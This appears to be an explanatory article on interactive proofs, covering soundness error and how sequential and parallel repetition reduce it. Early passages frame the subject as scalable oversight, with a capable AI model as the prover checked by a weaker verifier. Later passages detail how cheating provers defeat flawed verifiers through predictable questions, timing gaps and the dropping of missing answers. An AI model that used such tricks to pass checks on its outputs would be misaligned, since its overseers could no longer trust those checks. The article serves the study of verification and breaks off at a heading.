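# Sequential and parallel repetition of a check: soundness error and the cost of interaction rounds

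## Provers, rounds and the chance of accepting a false claim

In an interactive proof, one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier does not trust the prover and usually lacks the computing power or information to settle the claim alone. Theoretical computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985. *Computational Complexity* (2023), a set of lecture notes from the University of Ottawa, compares it to the cross-examination of a suspect in court, because the questioner can ask for more detail and can base the next question on the last answer.

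In research on AI oversight, the prover is a capable AI model and the verifier is a person or a weaker model. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and lists the laws the company has broken. A legal expert could check the list by reading all the records, but that is a lot of work for a single training label. Asking the model a short series of well-chosen questions would take less work, if the verifier could trust the outcome.

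In a round, the verifier sends questions and waits for the answers before sending more. If there are several provers, the verifier may question all of them in the same round, as Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser define the term in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*. The Ottawa notes instead count each message as a round, so one question and its answer make two rounds.

### Completeness and soundness

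Completeness and soundness make such a procedure worth running. Completeness means that an honest prover, who follows the instructions, gets a true claim accepted, always or with high probability. Soundness means that a false claim will probably fail whatever the prover does, as Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson put it in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any cheating strategy gets a false claim accepted. Because it is a worst-case figure, it does not depend on how skilful or ill-intentioned a particular prover is.

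Interaction is useful only if the verifier uses randomness. If its questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could work them all out beforehand and send every answer in a single message, so the conversation would add nothing to a written proof. The Ottawa notes give a classic example in which the prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two by a coin toss, shuffles its labels, shows the result to the prover and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly, so completeness is perfect. If they are the same up to relabelling, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess and the soundness error is 1/2.

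A *proof*, in the strict sense, is sound against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power. An *argument* is sound only against provers with limited computing power, usually those that run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, call the first guarantee statistical and the second computational. In an argument, convincing answers for a false claim may exist, but finding them would mean solving some problem, such as breaking a cryptographic scheme, that no known method solves fast enough. A cheating prover's chance of success therefore depends on how long it can compute.

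The weaker guarantee can require much less interaction. Chen and colleagues design protocols of both kinds for computations that consult an outside source, such as a human expert, where later queries may depend on earlier answers. The number of rounds in their proof grows with the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in the computation, while the number in their argument stays constant. However, the argument relies on unproven mathematical assumptions, and Guan and colleagues question whether it is prudent to rely on these for overseeing AI when AI is itself bringing such assumptions under closer scrutiny.

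### Two provers who cannot talk

Adding a second prover makes it possible to constrain a prover of unlimited power without assuming that some problem is hard to solve. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) proposed this in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, when cryptography rested on a few problems, nearly all from number theory, that might have turned out to be easy. In their model, the two provers can agree on any joint strategy in advance, but once the questioning starts, neither can send the other a message or see the other's exchange with the verifier. Ben-Or and colleagues compare the provers to two suspects who rehearse an alibi and then sit in separate rooms. They also suggest a more practical version, in which a bank customer proves identity by inserting two cards into a machine that stops the cards from communicating.

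Separating the provers helps because neither knows which question the other received. A lone prover sees all the questions and can make its answers fit one another. Separated provers must each give an answer that will be consistent with whatever the other might say, and they can only do this reliably by describing the same underlying facts, which don't exist if the claim is false.

The simplest setting of this kind is the two-prover one-round game, in which each prover gets one question and gives one answer. Following Raz, in *Parallel Repetition of Two Prover Games*, a game consists of a set of possible questions and a set of possible answers for each prover, a probability distribution P from which the verifier draws a pair of questions (x, y), and a fixed rule V. The rule equals 1 if the provers win with their answers and 0 if they lose. Since prover 1 sees only x and prover 2 sees only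 y, their strategy is a pair of functions, a(x) and b(y). The value of the game is the best winning probability they can reach:

v = max over all strategies (a, b) of Σ P(x, y) · V(x, y, a(x), b(y)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of questions. The distance from certainty, ε = 1 − v, is the gap. When the claim behind the game is false, v is exactly the probability with which the best cheats get it accepted.

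Provers cannot improve their chance of success by tossing coins or sharing a list of random numbers, so the definition only needs to cover fixed strategies. A randomised strategy's success rate is an average over fixed strategies, and at least one of these does at least as well as the average.

### A false claim about four vertices

The complete graph on four vertices consists of four points, called vertices, and six lines, called edges, that join every two of them. The provers claim that three colours are enough to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. This is false, because each vertex has an edge to the other three, so all four need different colours.

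The verifier checks the claim as follows.

1. It picks one of the six edges at random and asks prover 1 for the colours of both ends.
2. In the same round, it picks one of the two ends of that edge by a coin toss and asks prover 2 for the colour of that vertex.
3. It accepts if the two colours from prover 1 differ and if the provers agree on the vertex that both of them coloured.

Prover 1 knows that prover 2 received one of two vertices, but not which one. Prover 2 knows only its own vertex, where three edges meet. The six edges have two ends each, which gives twelve equally likely pairs of questions, so we can find the value by finding the fewest of these pairs that the provers can lose.

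The provers must lose on at least one of the twelve question pairs. Prover 2's strategy is a colouring of the whole graph, fixed before the game begins. With four vertices and only three colours, two vertices must share a colour, and an edge joins them. If the verifier picks that edge and prover 1 gives both ends the same colour, the provers lose whichever end prover 2 receives. If prover 1 gives the ends different colours, at least one differs from prover 2's colour for that end, and the provers lose when the coin toss selects it. The value is therefore at most 11/12.

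The provers can play so that they lose on only one of the 12 question pairs. Prover 2 can colour A red, B green, C blue and D red. Prover 1 uses the same colouring on the five edges where it works. On the edge between A and D, where both ends would be red, prover 1 answers red for A and green for D. The provers then lose only if the verifier picks that edge (probability 1/6) and asks prover 2 about D (probability 1/2), for a total probability of 1/12. The value is exactly 11/12 and the gap is 1/12.

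The check needs a second prover to keep the answers consistent with one fixed colouring. A single prover could answer red and green for any edge, repeat the matching colour when asked about one end, and pass every time, even if the graph had no valid colouring.

The second prover does not fully tie the first to a fixed colouring, though. If a colouring of the four vertices were fixed in writing and the verifier inspected a random edge, it would accept a false claim at most 5 times in 6. With two provers it accepts 11 times in 12, because prover 1 can lie about the bad edge and the second question exposes the lie only half the time. Guan and colleagues prove a general bound on this loss. Suppose a check asks q questions and has soundness error s against a prover whose answer to each question cannot depend on the others. If the verifier instead puts all q questions to one prover and a random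 one of them to a second, the error is at most 1 − (1 − s)/q. With s = 5/6 and q = 2 this gives 11/12, so the four-vertex game meets the bound exactly. O'Donnell and Chen (2005), in *Label Cover and 2-Prover 1-Round Game*, make the same count for logical formulas built from three-variable clauses. There prover 1 receives a clause, prover 2 receives one of its variables, and a failed clause is guaranteed to be caught by only one of the three possible checks.

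Bigger graphs can be much worse for the verifier. If a graph has m edges and k is the smallest number of them that any three-colouring leaves with equal ends, the reasoning above gives a value of 1 − k/(2m). With a thousand edges and a single unavoidable clash, the provers can fool the verifier 1,999 times in 2,000.

### Running the check more than once

In one run of the four-vertex game, cheating provers who play as well as possible fool the verifier 11 times in 12, or about 92 per cent of the time. If the edge between A and D is removed, the colouring red, green, blue, red becomes legitimate, and honest provers win every time. A single acceptance is therefore very weak evidence that a claim is true. If the claim was initially as likely to be true as false, and cheats play as well as possible, an acceptance raises the probability that it is true only from 50 per cent to 12/23, or about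 52 per cent. A single rejection, however, proves that either the claim is false or the provers did not play honestly.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the check until the soundness error falls to some target δ, say one in a million. Each repetition is called a copy. If honest provers always win the game, the verifier can require every copy to succeed. If they sometimes fail, it can accept when most copies succeed.

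In sequential repetition, the verifier runs the copies one after another, sending each question only after the previous answers have arrived. The overall soundness error is the product of the copies' soundness errors, but each copy adds another round.

In parallel repetition, the verifier draws the questions for each copy independently, sends them to the same provers in one batch and collects the answers together. This adds no rounds, but each prover sees all its questions before answering any, so its answer in one copy can depend on its question in another.

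Minzer (2022), in *Topics in Theoretical Computer Science*, also describes giving each copy its own pair of provers. Each prover then sees only one question, but the verifier has to find the provers and keep them all apart. The table shows what n copies of the four-vertex game require under each arrangement.

| | Sequential | Parallel | A new pair for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | n | 1 | 1 |
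| Provers | 2 | 2 | 2n |
| Questions in one message to a prover | 1 | n | 1 |
| Copies the verifier must check | n | n | n |

Which of these quantities matters most depends on the use. Minzer needs a game with exactly two provers and one round to prove that certain optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. Message length matters when a prover can take in only a limited amount at once.

The verifier's work grows with the number of copies in all three columns. For the single-prover proofs that Chen and colleagues build on, a batch of σ copies leaves the number of rounds unchanged but multiplies the communication and both parties' running times by σ. In AI oversight, part of the verifier's work may be human judgement, since some checks end with a question to an expert, and batching does not reduce the effort each answer takes.

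## Sequential repetition: why the error multiplies

In sequential repetition, the soundness error multiplies across the copies. If a game has value v, the provers' best strategy wins all n copies with probability exactly vⁿ. This holds even though the copies need not be independent. By the tenth copy, for example, the provers have seen nine sets of questions and may know how the verifier judged each answer, and they can use all of this to plan their next move.

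### The proof

For any copy i, let h be everything that happened before it: the earlier questions and answers, the verifier's decisions and any coins the provers tossed.

1. Suppose that both provers know all of h. In practice they may know less, but extra knowledge can only help them.
2. For any given h, prover 1's answer in copy i depends only on its new question x, and prover 2's answer only on its new question y. Their behaviour is therefore a pair of functions, a_h(x) and b_h(y), which is an ordinary strategy for a single copy.
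3. The verifier draws x and y afresh, without regard to h. By the definition of the value, the provers win copy i with probability at most v.

Since this holds for every history, it also holds on average over the histories in which the provers won all the earlier copies. If Wᵢ is the event that they win copy i, then

Pr[W₁ and … and Wₙ] = Pr[W₁] · Pr[W₂ | W₁] · … · Pr[Wₙ | W₁, …, Wₙ₋₁] ≤ vⁿ.

The provers reach vⁿ by playing their best single-copy strategy in every copy and ignoring earlier copies. In the four-vertex colouring game, they could instead move the clash from the edge between A and D to a different edge after each copy. This doesn't help, because the verifier picks the next edge at random and their chance of losing is still at least 1/12.

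The proof already assumes that both provers know the whole history, so it still holds if they meet between copies and agree on a new plan. It requires only that they cannot communicate from the moment the verifier draws the next questions until both have answered.

Physicists rely on this in Bell tests, which have the form of a two-prover game. Two separated particles take the place of the provers, random measurement settings are the questions, and the results are the answers. Physicists try to show that the particles win more often than any provers with a prearranged plan could. Rosenfeld, Burchardt and colleagues (2016), in *Event-Ready Bell Test Using Entangled Atoms Simultaneously Closing Detection and Locality Loopholes*, placed two atoms 398 metres apart, a distance that light takes 1,328 nanoseconds to cross. They finished each measurement within 1,093 nanoseconds, so no signal could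 pass between the atoms during a round. Rounds came once or twice a minute, which left time for signals between them, but the statistical analysis allows each result to depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds.

### How many rounds a target error takes

To bring the soundness error down to δ, the verifier needs vⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (−ln v), rounded up.

When the gap ε is small, −ln v is only slightly larger than ε, so n is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε. For the four-vertex game and a target error of one in a million, the exact formula gives 13.816/0.0870, or 159 rounds, and the approximation gives 166.

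| Check | Soundness error of one copy | Rounds for one in a million | Rounds for one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks that may be the same | 1/2 | 20 | 30 |
| Colouring game on four vertices | 11/12 | 159 | 239 |
| Colouring game with 1,000 edges and one unavoidable clash | 1,999/2,000 | 27,625 | 41,437 |

Making the target error a thousand times smaller adds only 50% more rounds, but halving the gap doubles the number of rounds.

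If honest provers never fail, the verifier can stop at the first rejection instead of running every round. Cheating provers who play the four-vertex game optimally reach their first loss after 12 copies on average, so the verifier usually runs all 159 rounds only when the provers are honest.

### When honest provers sometimes fail

If honest provers fail in 2 per cent of copies and the verifier requires all 159 copies to pass, it accepts a true claim only about 4 per cent of the time. Chung and Pass (2015), in *Tight Parallel Repetition Theorems for Public-Coin Arguments Using KL-Divergence*, describe the usual remedy, a verifier that accepts when the share of passes exceeds some threshold.

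Let c be the probability that honest provers pass one copy, s the soundness error of one copy and Δ = c − s the difference. The verifier runs k copies and accepts if at least k(c + s)/2 of them pass, which puts the threshold halfway between what honest provers and the best cheats can expect. *Separating QMA from QCIP with a Classical Oracle* (2026) contains a full proof that both kinds of mistake then have probability at most

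exp(−kΔ²/2).

The proof for cheating provers again considers one copy at a time. Let Xᵢ be 1 if they pass copy i and 0 if they fail. Whatever happened in the earlier copies, they pass copy i with probability at most s. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, then implies that the average of exp(t(Xᵢ − s)), given that history, is at most exp(t²/8) for any t ≥ 0. Because this bound holds after every history, we can multiply the bounds for the k copies, so the average of exp(t(X₁ + … + Xₖ − ks)) is at most exp(kt²/8). To reach the threshold, the provers must pass at least ks + kΔ/2 copies. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(kt²/8 − tkΔ/2). Choosing t = 2Δ reduces this bound to exp(−kΔ²/2), which proves the result.

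The number of copies now grows with 1/Δ² rather than 1/ε. If honest provers pass the colouring game 98 per cent of the time, Δ is about 0.063, and the formula gives 6,889 copies for an error of one in a million.

The true requirement is much lower, because the formula ignores how little the number of passes varies when s is close to 1. Elkouss and Wehner (2015), in *(Nearly) optimal P-values for all Bell inequalities*, prove an exact limit for games that the provers either win or lose. The probability of winning at least m copies out of n is at most

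Σ C(n, i) · vⁱ · (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of n. This is the binomial distribution, the same one that governs independent tosses of a biased coin, and provers with no memory at all can reach it. Setting m = n gives vⁿ again. With this formula, about 1,600 copies are enough in the example. That is still ten times as many as when honest provers never fail.

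The choice of formula can determine what an experiment shows. In the CHSH game, the most common Bell test, each prover receives a random bit as a question and returns a bit as an answer. They win by giving different answers when both questions are 1 and the same answer otherwise. Provers with a prearranged plan must lose on at least one of the four question pairs, so the value is 3/4. Elkouss and Wehner apply their formula to an experiment in Delft that recorded 196 wins in 245 rounds, and find that provers with such a plan would win at least that many rounds with probability at most about 0.039. The experiment would have needed about 200 or 214 wins to get the same figure from two looser formulas used earlier, and 214 is more than quantum theory allows.

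These results depend on the verifier simply counting passes. *Bell nonlocality with a single shot* (2020) likewise says that memory gives provers no advantage over playing each round independently when the measure is the number of wins. *Quantum nonlocality, Bell inequalities and the memory loophole* notes that physicists have traditionally used a different measure, in which the verifier works out a separate success rate for each question pair and then averages the rates. A loss on a pair that has come up often then lowers the average less than a loss on a rare one, so provers who remember how often each pair has come up can choose their losses accordingly.

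### What the verifier has to get right

The proof assumes that the provers cannot predict the next questions. This assumption fails if the verifier uses each of the six edges of the four-vertex graph once, in random order. Provers who talk between copies then risk being caught only in the first copy. After that, they can move the clash to an edge the verifier has already used and win the remaining five copies for certain. They pass all six with probability 11/12, or about 92 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for six independent draws.

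A small, known bias does much less harm, and the verifier can correct for it. In the CHSH game, the provers choose to lose on the least likely question pair. Elkouss and Wehner show that if the probability of each question bit can differ from 1/2 by τ, the value rises from 3/4 to 3/4 + τ − τ². In the Delft experiment, τ was about 0.00001, so the correction was negligible. An unknown link between past events and future questions is harder to deal with. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that their analysis allows for memory in the atoms but not in the devices that generate the random settings.

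Timing also matters. If the provers are still in contact when the questions arrive, they can share the questions and win the colouring game every time, as a single prover would. If a prover receives its next question before answering the current one, its current answer can depend on both, and the copies are no longer sequential. A prover that can redo a round, as it can when a hash function supplies the questions, can keep trying until it gets questions that suit it.

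The verifier should also count a missing answer as a loss. If it instead discards every copy in which a prover fails to reply, prover 1 can stay silent whenever it receives the edge between A and D, and the provers then win every copy that counts. The verifier can, however, safely let the provers call off a copy before it draws its questions. Elkouss and Wehner prove that their limit holds even if the provers control which attempts go ahead, as long as the questions are independent of that decision.

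### Provers with limited computing power

Sequential repetition also works for arguments, but the proof needs more care. The prover starts each copy after the first with a history of the earlier ones, and that history might contain something that a new prover with limited computing power could not compute.

In *Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP*, Damgård and Pfitzmann (1997) bound the error of sequential repetition by drawing all possible runs as a tree. Each branch is one set of random choices in a copy, and they cut off the branches on which the verifier rejects. Suppose that one copy has soundness error s, and that a prover passes all m copies with probability greater than sᵐ. Then enough branches survive that, at some point in the tree, more than a fraction s of the next branches lead to acceptance. A prover that starts from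 that point passes a single copy with probability greater than s, which contradicts the soundness error of that copy.

How much this proves depends on whether a cheating prover can reach that point. If the single-copy limit also covers provers with prepared advice, the advice can be the prover's state at that point, and the error after m copies is at most sᵐ. Without advice, the prover has to find a good point by trial and error. For this case, Damgård and Pfitzmann show only that the error becomes negligible, meaning it eventually falls below one over any polynomial. Chung and Pass credit Damgård and Pfitzmann, Babai and Moran, and Goldreich with the general result that sequential repetition reduces the error of proofs and arguments at an essentially optimal rate.

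Many practical protocols base every copy on one instance of a hard problem, such as a single hash function. A prover who finds two inputs with the same hash can then cheat in all the copies at once, however many there are. Damgård and Pfitzmann's protocol is of this type. Its soundness error is 3/4 per copy, so 121 copies bring the error to 2⁻⁵⁰ as long as the prover can't find such a pair of inputs. Damgård and Pfitzmann therefore state the guarantee in terms of the time needed to find one. Anyone who can pass m copies in time T with probability p, greater than (3/4)ᵐ, can also find a pair in an expected time of about 10T/(p − (3/4)ᵐ).

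Haitner writes in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* that sequential repetition reduces the error exponentially "in most computational models". Nobody has established this in general for the "inefficient-verifier proofs of quantumness" that Morimae and Yamakawa (2023) study in *Quantum Advantage from One-Way Functions*. In these checks, a prover tries to show that it is a quantum computer, and a cheating prover is an ordinary computer. The verifier asks its questions quickly but may need unlimited time to judge the answers.

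They give the example of a cheat that always passes for 99 per cent of the possible outcomes of its coin tosses and always fails for the rest, so it passes one copy with probability 0.99. If it tosses its coins once and reuses the result, it passes either every copy or none, and its chance of passing all of them stays at 0.99 however many there are. After a first pass, its chance of passing again is 1, which the proof for games rules out.

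If the verifier were fast, a soundness error of 0.99 would exclude such a cheat, because it could simulate the verifier in private, test its coins and replace any bad ones, and so succeed in a single copy with probability close to 1. When judging the answers takes unlimited time, the cheat cannot run this test, so the example does not violate the 0.99 limit for a single copy. The example does not prove that repetition fails for any particular protocol, but it rules out the usual proof that repetition works.

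Morimae and Yamakawa solve this by requiring "strong soundness" of a single copy, meaning that a cheat's chance of passing is at most about s for almost every fixed result of its coin tosses. A threshold verifier can then make the error negligible with λ/(c − s)² copies, where the security parameter λ sets the overall level of security. Morimae and Yamakawa prove that their own protocol meets the condition with s = 7/8. Assuming soundness against provers with prepared advice would also work, since the advice could include a good set of coin tosses, but Morimae and Yamakawa wanted to avoid the stronger cryptographic assumptions this requires.

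A cheating quantum prover also complicates the proof because it can carry a quantum state from one copy to the next. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so the proof cannot restart the prover from the same point arbitrarily many times. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (2026) proves a threshold result for provers whose prepared advice is classical, with new keys and questions in every copy. *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing It* (2026) avoids copying the state for protocols with a property called "testable soundness". Its proof picks one copy at random, simulates all the earlier ones, and uses the state the prover has reached by then.

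## Parallel repetition with a single prover

A verifier who runs copies of the two-networks check in sequence needs 20 rounds to bring the soundness error below one in a million. With a single prover, the verifier can instead send 20 shuffled networks in one message and require 20 correct answers, which gives the same error of 1/2²⁰. In general, n copies of a single-prover proof with soundness error s have error exactly sⁿ when the verifier runs them as a batch.

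The prover can reach sⁿ by playing its best single-copy strategy in every copy. Proving that it cannot do better is harder, because the prover sees the questions in all the copies and can use them together. Goldreich (2025), in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems*, warns that we can't assume independent play is best, since that assumption is false for several provers and for arguments.

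### Why seeing all the questions does not help

In a one-round check, the verifier tosses some coins, uses them to compute a question q, and later uses the same coins to judge the answer. For each q, let p(q) be the probability that the best possible answer passes. The average of p(q) over the verifier's questions is s.

In a batch, the questions q₁, …, qₙ come from separate coin tosses. The prover knows q₁ but not which coins led to it, and the other questions contain no information about those coins. Its answer to q₁ may depend on q₂, but q₂ does not affect which answer to q₁ is best. For any given questions and answers, the probability that all n copies pass is therefore a product of n probabilities, and the one for copy i is at most p(qᵢ). Since the questions are independent, the average of this product over all questions is at most sⁿ.

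For protocols with several rounds, Goldreich applies the same reasoning at every stage. Imagine a tree with a branch for every message that either side could send. Each point in the tree has a value, which is the probability that the verifier will accept if the prover plays as well as possible from there on. We can work out the values backwards from the end:

1. At the end of the conversation, the value is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects.
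2. Where the prover sends the next message, the value is the highest of the values it can move to.
3. Where the verifier sends the next message, the value is the average of the values that can follow, weighted by the probability of each message.

The value at the start of a single copy is s. A point in the batch consists of n points, one in each copy, and its value is always the product of their values. This holds at the end, because the verifier accepts the batch only if every copy passes. If it holds after a prover's message, it also holds before it, because the prover can choose its message in each copy freely, and a product of non-negative numbers is largest when every factor is as large as possible. The same is true for a verifier's message, because the verifier draws its messages independently across copies, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their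 averages. The value at the start of the batch is therefore sⁿ.

Suppose, for example, that the prover can choose a move with value 0.9 or 0.5 in one copy and 0.6 or 0.2 in another. The four combinations have values 0.54, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.10, and the best one uses the better move in each copy. This step requires one party who sees everything and chooses all the answers, so the proof does not apply to two separated provers.

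Goldreich's proof also applies when the copies check different claims, and the combined error is then the product of the individual errors. A true claim that an honest prover can always get accepted contributes a factor of 1, so batching a false claim with nine true ones does not change the false claim's maximum chance of being accepted.

### Accepting when enough copies pass

When the verifier accepts if enough copies pass, the proof for sequential repetition does not work for parallel repetition, because it relies on the prover passing each copy with probability at most s, whatever happened in the earlier copies.

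In a batch, the outcome of one copy can depend on the question in another. Suppose half of a check's questions are easy and the other half are impossible, so that s = 1/2. With two copies, the prover can fail copy 1 on purpose whenever the question in copy 2 is easy. Given that copy 1 failed, copy 2 then passes with probability 2/3. The prover gains nothing by failing copies it could have passed, but the copy-by-copy argument no longer holds.

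Goldreich's proof instead starts from the product rule. For any group of j copies, the probability that all of them pass is at most sʲ, because a prover who faced only those copies could play the verifier's part in the others itself. The extra ingredient is a theorem that Panconesi and Srinivasan published in 1997. If this limit holds for every group, the number of passes obeys the usual bound for independent events, even though the copies may be linked. The probability that more than a share a of k copies pass, for any a above s, is then at most

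exp(−2k(a − s)²).

If the threshold is halfway between s and the honest pass rate c, the bound is exp(−kΔ²/2) with Δ = c − s, the same as for sequential repetition.

Goldreich also gives a shorter argument for a majority rule. If at least half the k copies pass, then some group of k/2 copies all pass. There are at most 2ᵏ such groups, and each passes with probability at most s^(k/2), so the probability that at least half the copies pass is at most (2√s)ᵏ. This bound shrinks as k grows only if s is less than 1/4, so larger errors need the 1997 theorem.

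Goldreich conjectures that independent play is also the best way to win a majority. Arunachalam, Molina and Russo (2013), in *Quantum hedging in two-round prover-verifier interactions*, describe this as immediate for checks with one question and one answer. The backwards argument extends the result to any number of rounds if we replace the product with G(v₁, …, vₖ), the probability that at least r of k independent coins land heads when coin i lands heads with probability vᵢ.

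- G never falls when one of the vᵢ rises, so the prover should still choose the move with the highest value in each copy.
- If the other values stay fixed, G changes in a straight line with each vᵢ. Averaging G over the verifier's independent messages therefore gives the same result as applying G to the averages.

The prover's best chance of passing at least r copies is therefore exactly G(s, …, s), the binomial formula for sequential repetition with s in place of v. If honest provers pass two-thirds of the time and cheating provers one-third, an error of one in a million under a majority rule requires 249 copies by the exponential bound but only about 190 by the exact formula.

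The exact formula fails if the two sides exchange quantum states. *Hedging bets with correlated quantum strategies* (Molina and Watrous, 2011) describes a test that a prover can pass with probability at most 85 per cent. In a batch of two, its best chance of passing both is still the square of that, about 73 per cent. If it played the two tests independently, it would pass at least one about 97.9 per cent of the time, but by correlating its answers it can always pass at least one.

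The threshold rule still works, because a sensible verifier sets the threshold above s, and one pass out of two is well below 85 per cent. *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (2026) combines the limit on groups with a theorem like Panconesi and Srinivasan's, and shows that a number of copies proportional to log(1/δ)/Δ² is enough to reach a target error δ. *Quantum Strategies and Local Operations* (Gutoski, 2009) proves that batches also reduce the error when two provers compete before the verifier, as in AI debate.

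### Provers with limited computing power

The backwards argument assumes that the prover can find the best message at every point. A prover with limited computing power may not be able to, and the verifier's messages in one copy might help it with another. They cannot help in a public-coin protocol, because each message is the outcome of fresh coin tosses that a cheating prover could have made itself.

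Parallel repetition reduces the soundness error exponentially for public-coin arguments and for any argument with at most three messages in total. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2012), in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Constant-Round Arthur-Merlin Games*, proved that the error falls at an essentially optimal rate for public-coin arguments with a constant number of rounds. They note that most classical arguments are public-coin and take four messages.

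For other arguments, batching can fail completely, as Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed in 1997 in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* In a simple version of their four-message example, the verifier sends an encrypted bit, and the prover must reply with a different encryption of the same bit. The verifier then reveals its bit and the random numbers it used to encrypt it, and the prover must do the same. A cheat who cannot break the encryption passes a single copy half the time. In a batch of two, it can answer each copy with the encrypted bit from the other, then use the verifier's disclosures to open both. Both copies pass whenever the two bits are equal, so the error stays at 1/2. The protocol can be designed to keep the error from falling for any chosen number of copies, but its messages grow with that number. In *Parallel Repetition of Computationally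 Sound Protocols Revisited*, Pietrzak and Wikström (2007) removed this limitation under cryptographic assumptions, with an eight-message argument whose error is 3/4 and cannot be brought below 1/17 by any polynomial number of copies. Huang and Kalai (2025), in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, extended the positive results to cheats with quantum computers. For k copies of a public-coin argument with m messages, they prove that the error falls exponentially in k/m², so doubling the number of messages quadruples the copies their bound requires. For three-message arguments, the error falls exponentially in k.

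These failures are consistent with the product rule for proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power could decrypt the bit and win a single copy every time, so s would be 1.

A small change to the protocol can make batching work. In Haitner's method, the verifier of an m-round argument stops and accepts with probability 1/m in each round. This weakens a single copy, reducing its gap from ε to about ε/4. But a cheat who needs disclosures from other copies can no longer count on getting them, because some of those copies will stop early. Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia (2021), in *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments*, prove that n copies then have an error of about (1 − ε)^(n/m), ignoring constant factors in the exponent. The method therefore needs roughly m times as many copies as it would at the ideal rate, and they show that this loss is unavoidable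 for some protocols.

Another method, from Chung and Liu, uses homomorphic encryption, which lets the honest prover compute on the verifier's messages without decrypting them. Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments*, prove that with this method k copies have error at most sᵏ plus a negligible amount, even against cheating quantum provers. Their threshold version matches the binomial formula, again up to a negligible amount.

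### Written proofs that the verifier spot-checks

If the colouring in the four-vertex example is fixed in writing, checking t random edges instead of one reduces the error from 5/6 to (5/6)ᵗ, but it takes 2t reads. To keep it to two reads, the prover can write a much longer table with an entry for every list of t vertices. The verifier draws t edges, then reads one entry for their lower-numbered ends and one for their higher-numbered ends. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2023), in *On Parallel Repetition of PCPs*, found that the error then rises towards 1 as t grows, for every graph that three colours cannot colour. A cheating prover can colour every vertex in an entry red if the list includes vertex 1, and green if it does not. If any of the t edges touches vertex 1, that vertex is in the lower list and never in the upper one, so every edge gets one red end and one green end. Half the edges touch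 vertex 1, so this table fails once in 2ᵗ attempts. A better table fails once in 6ᵗ, so two copies raise the error from 5/6 to 35/36. Such cheating is possible because the longer table lets a vertex's colour depend on the rest of the list. Chiesa and colleagues therefore have the verifier also check that a vertex gets the same colour in every copy where it appears. The error is then at most a constant times (5/6)ᵗ, although the constant they prove is large.

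A single prover who answers interactively already sees every question within each copy of the check, so receiving the questions for all copies together doesn't help it pass. If the prover has unlimited computing power, the verifier has no reason to use extra rounds just to repeat the check.

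## Parallel repetition with two separated provers

The product rule for a single prover fails when a verifier sends a batch to two separated provers, and the soundness error can be far above vⁿ. Cheating provers can let the answer in one copy depend on the question in another.

### Feige's game

Uriel Feige published the simplest example in 1991. The verifier tosses two fair coins and sends one result, x, to prover 1 and the other, y, to prover 2. Each prover replies with a statement such as "prover 1 received 0" or "prover 2 received 1". The provers win if they make the same statement and it is true.

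The course notes *11/07 lecture* (2005) give an easy way to win half the time. Prover 1 always reports its own bit, and prover 2 always says that prover 1 received 0, so they win whenever x = 0.

No strategy does better. There are four equally likely question pairs. Suppose that for some value of x, the provers win with both values of y. Prover 2 must then make the same statement whether it receives 0 or 1, and the statement must be true both times, so it has to be about prover 1's bit. The statement is false for the other value of x, so the provers lose both of those pairs. If there is no such x, they win on at most one pair for each value of x. Either way, the provers win on at most two of the four pairs, so the value is 1/2.

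In a sequence of two copies, the provers therefore win both with probability at most 1/4. In a batch, they can win both with probability 1/2, using a strategy described in *A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games*. Prover 1's bits in the two copies are x₁ and x₂, and prover 2's are y₁ and y₂.

| | Statement in copy 1 | Statement in copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover 1 | "Prover 1 received x₁" | "Prover 2 received x₁" |
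| Prover 2 | "Prover 1 received y₂" | "Prover 2 received y₂" |

If x₁ = y₂, the statements match and are true in both copies, so the provers win both. If x₁ ≠ y₂, the statements match in neither copy, and the provers lose both. Each case occurs with probability 1/2.

Only one step of this strategy would be impossible in sequential play. Prover 2's statement in copy 1 uses y₂, which the verifier would not send until it had the answers to copy 1. Prover 1 could play the same way in sequence, because it would already have seen x₁ by copy 2.

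Researchers at first expected errors to multiply in parallel repetition as they do in sequential repetition. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proposed parallel repetition in 1988, according to the notes for the University of Washington's *CSE 533*. Fortnow later found a game in which provers win two parallel copies with probability above v². In Feige's game, adding a second copy does not reduce the error at all.

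Larger batches reduce the soundness error, but slowly. The provers can group the copies in pairs and use the same strategy on each pair, which wins all n copies with probability (1/2)^(n/2) when n is even. They beat 20 parallel copies about once in a thousand attempts, whereas 20 sequential copies would limit them to about once in a million. A parallel batch needs at least 39 copies to reach that level.

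### How the provers gain

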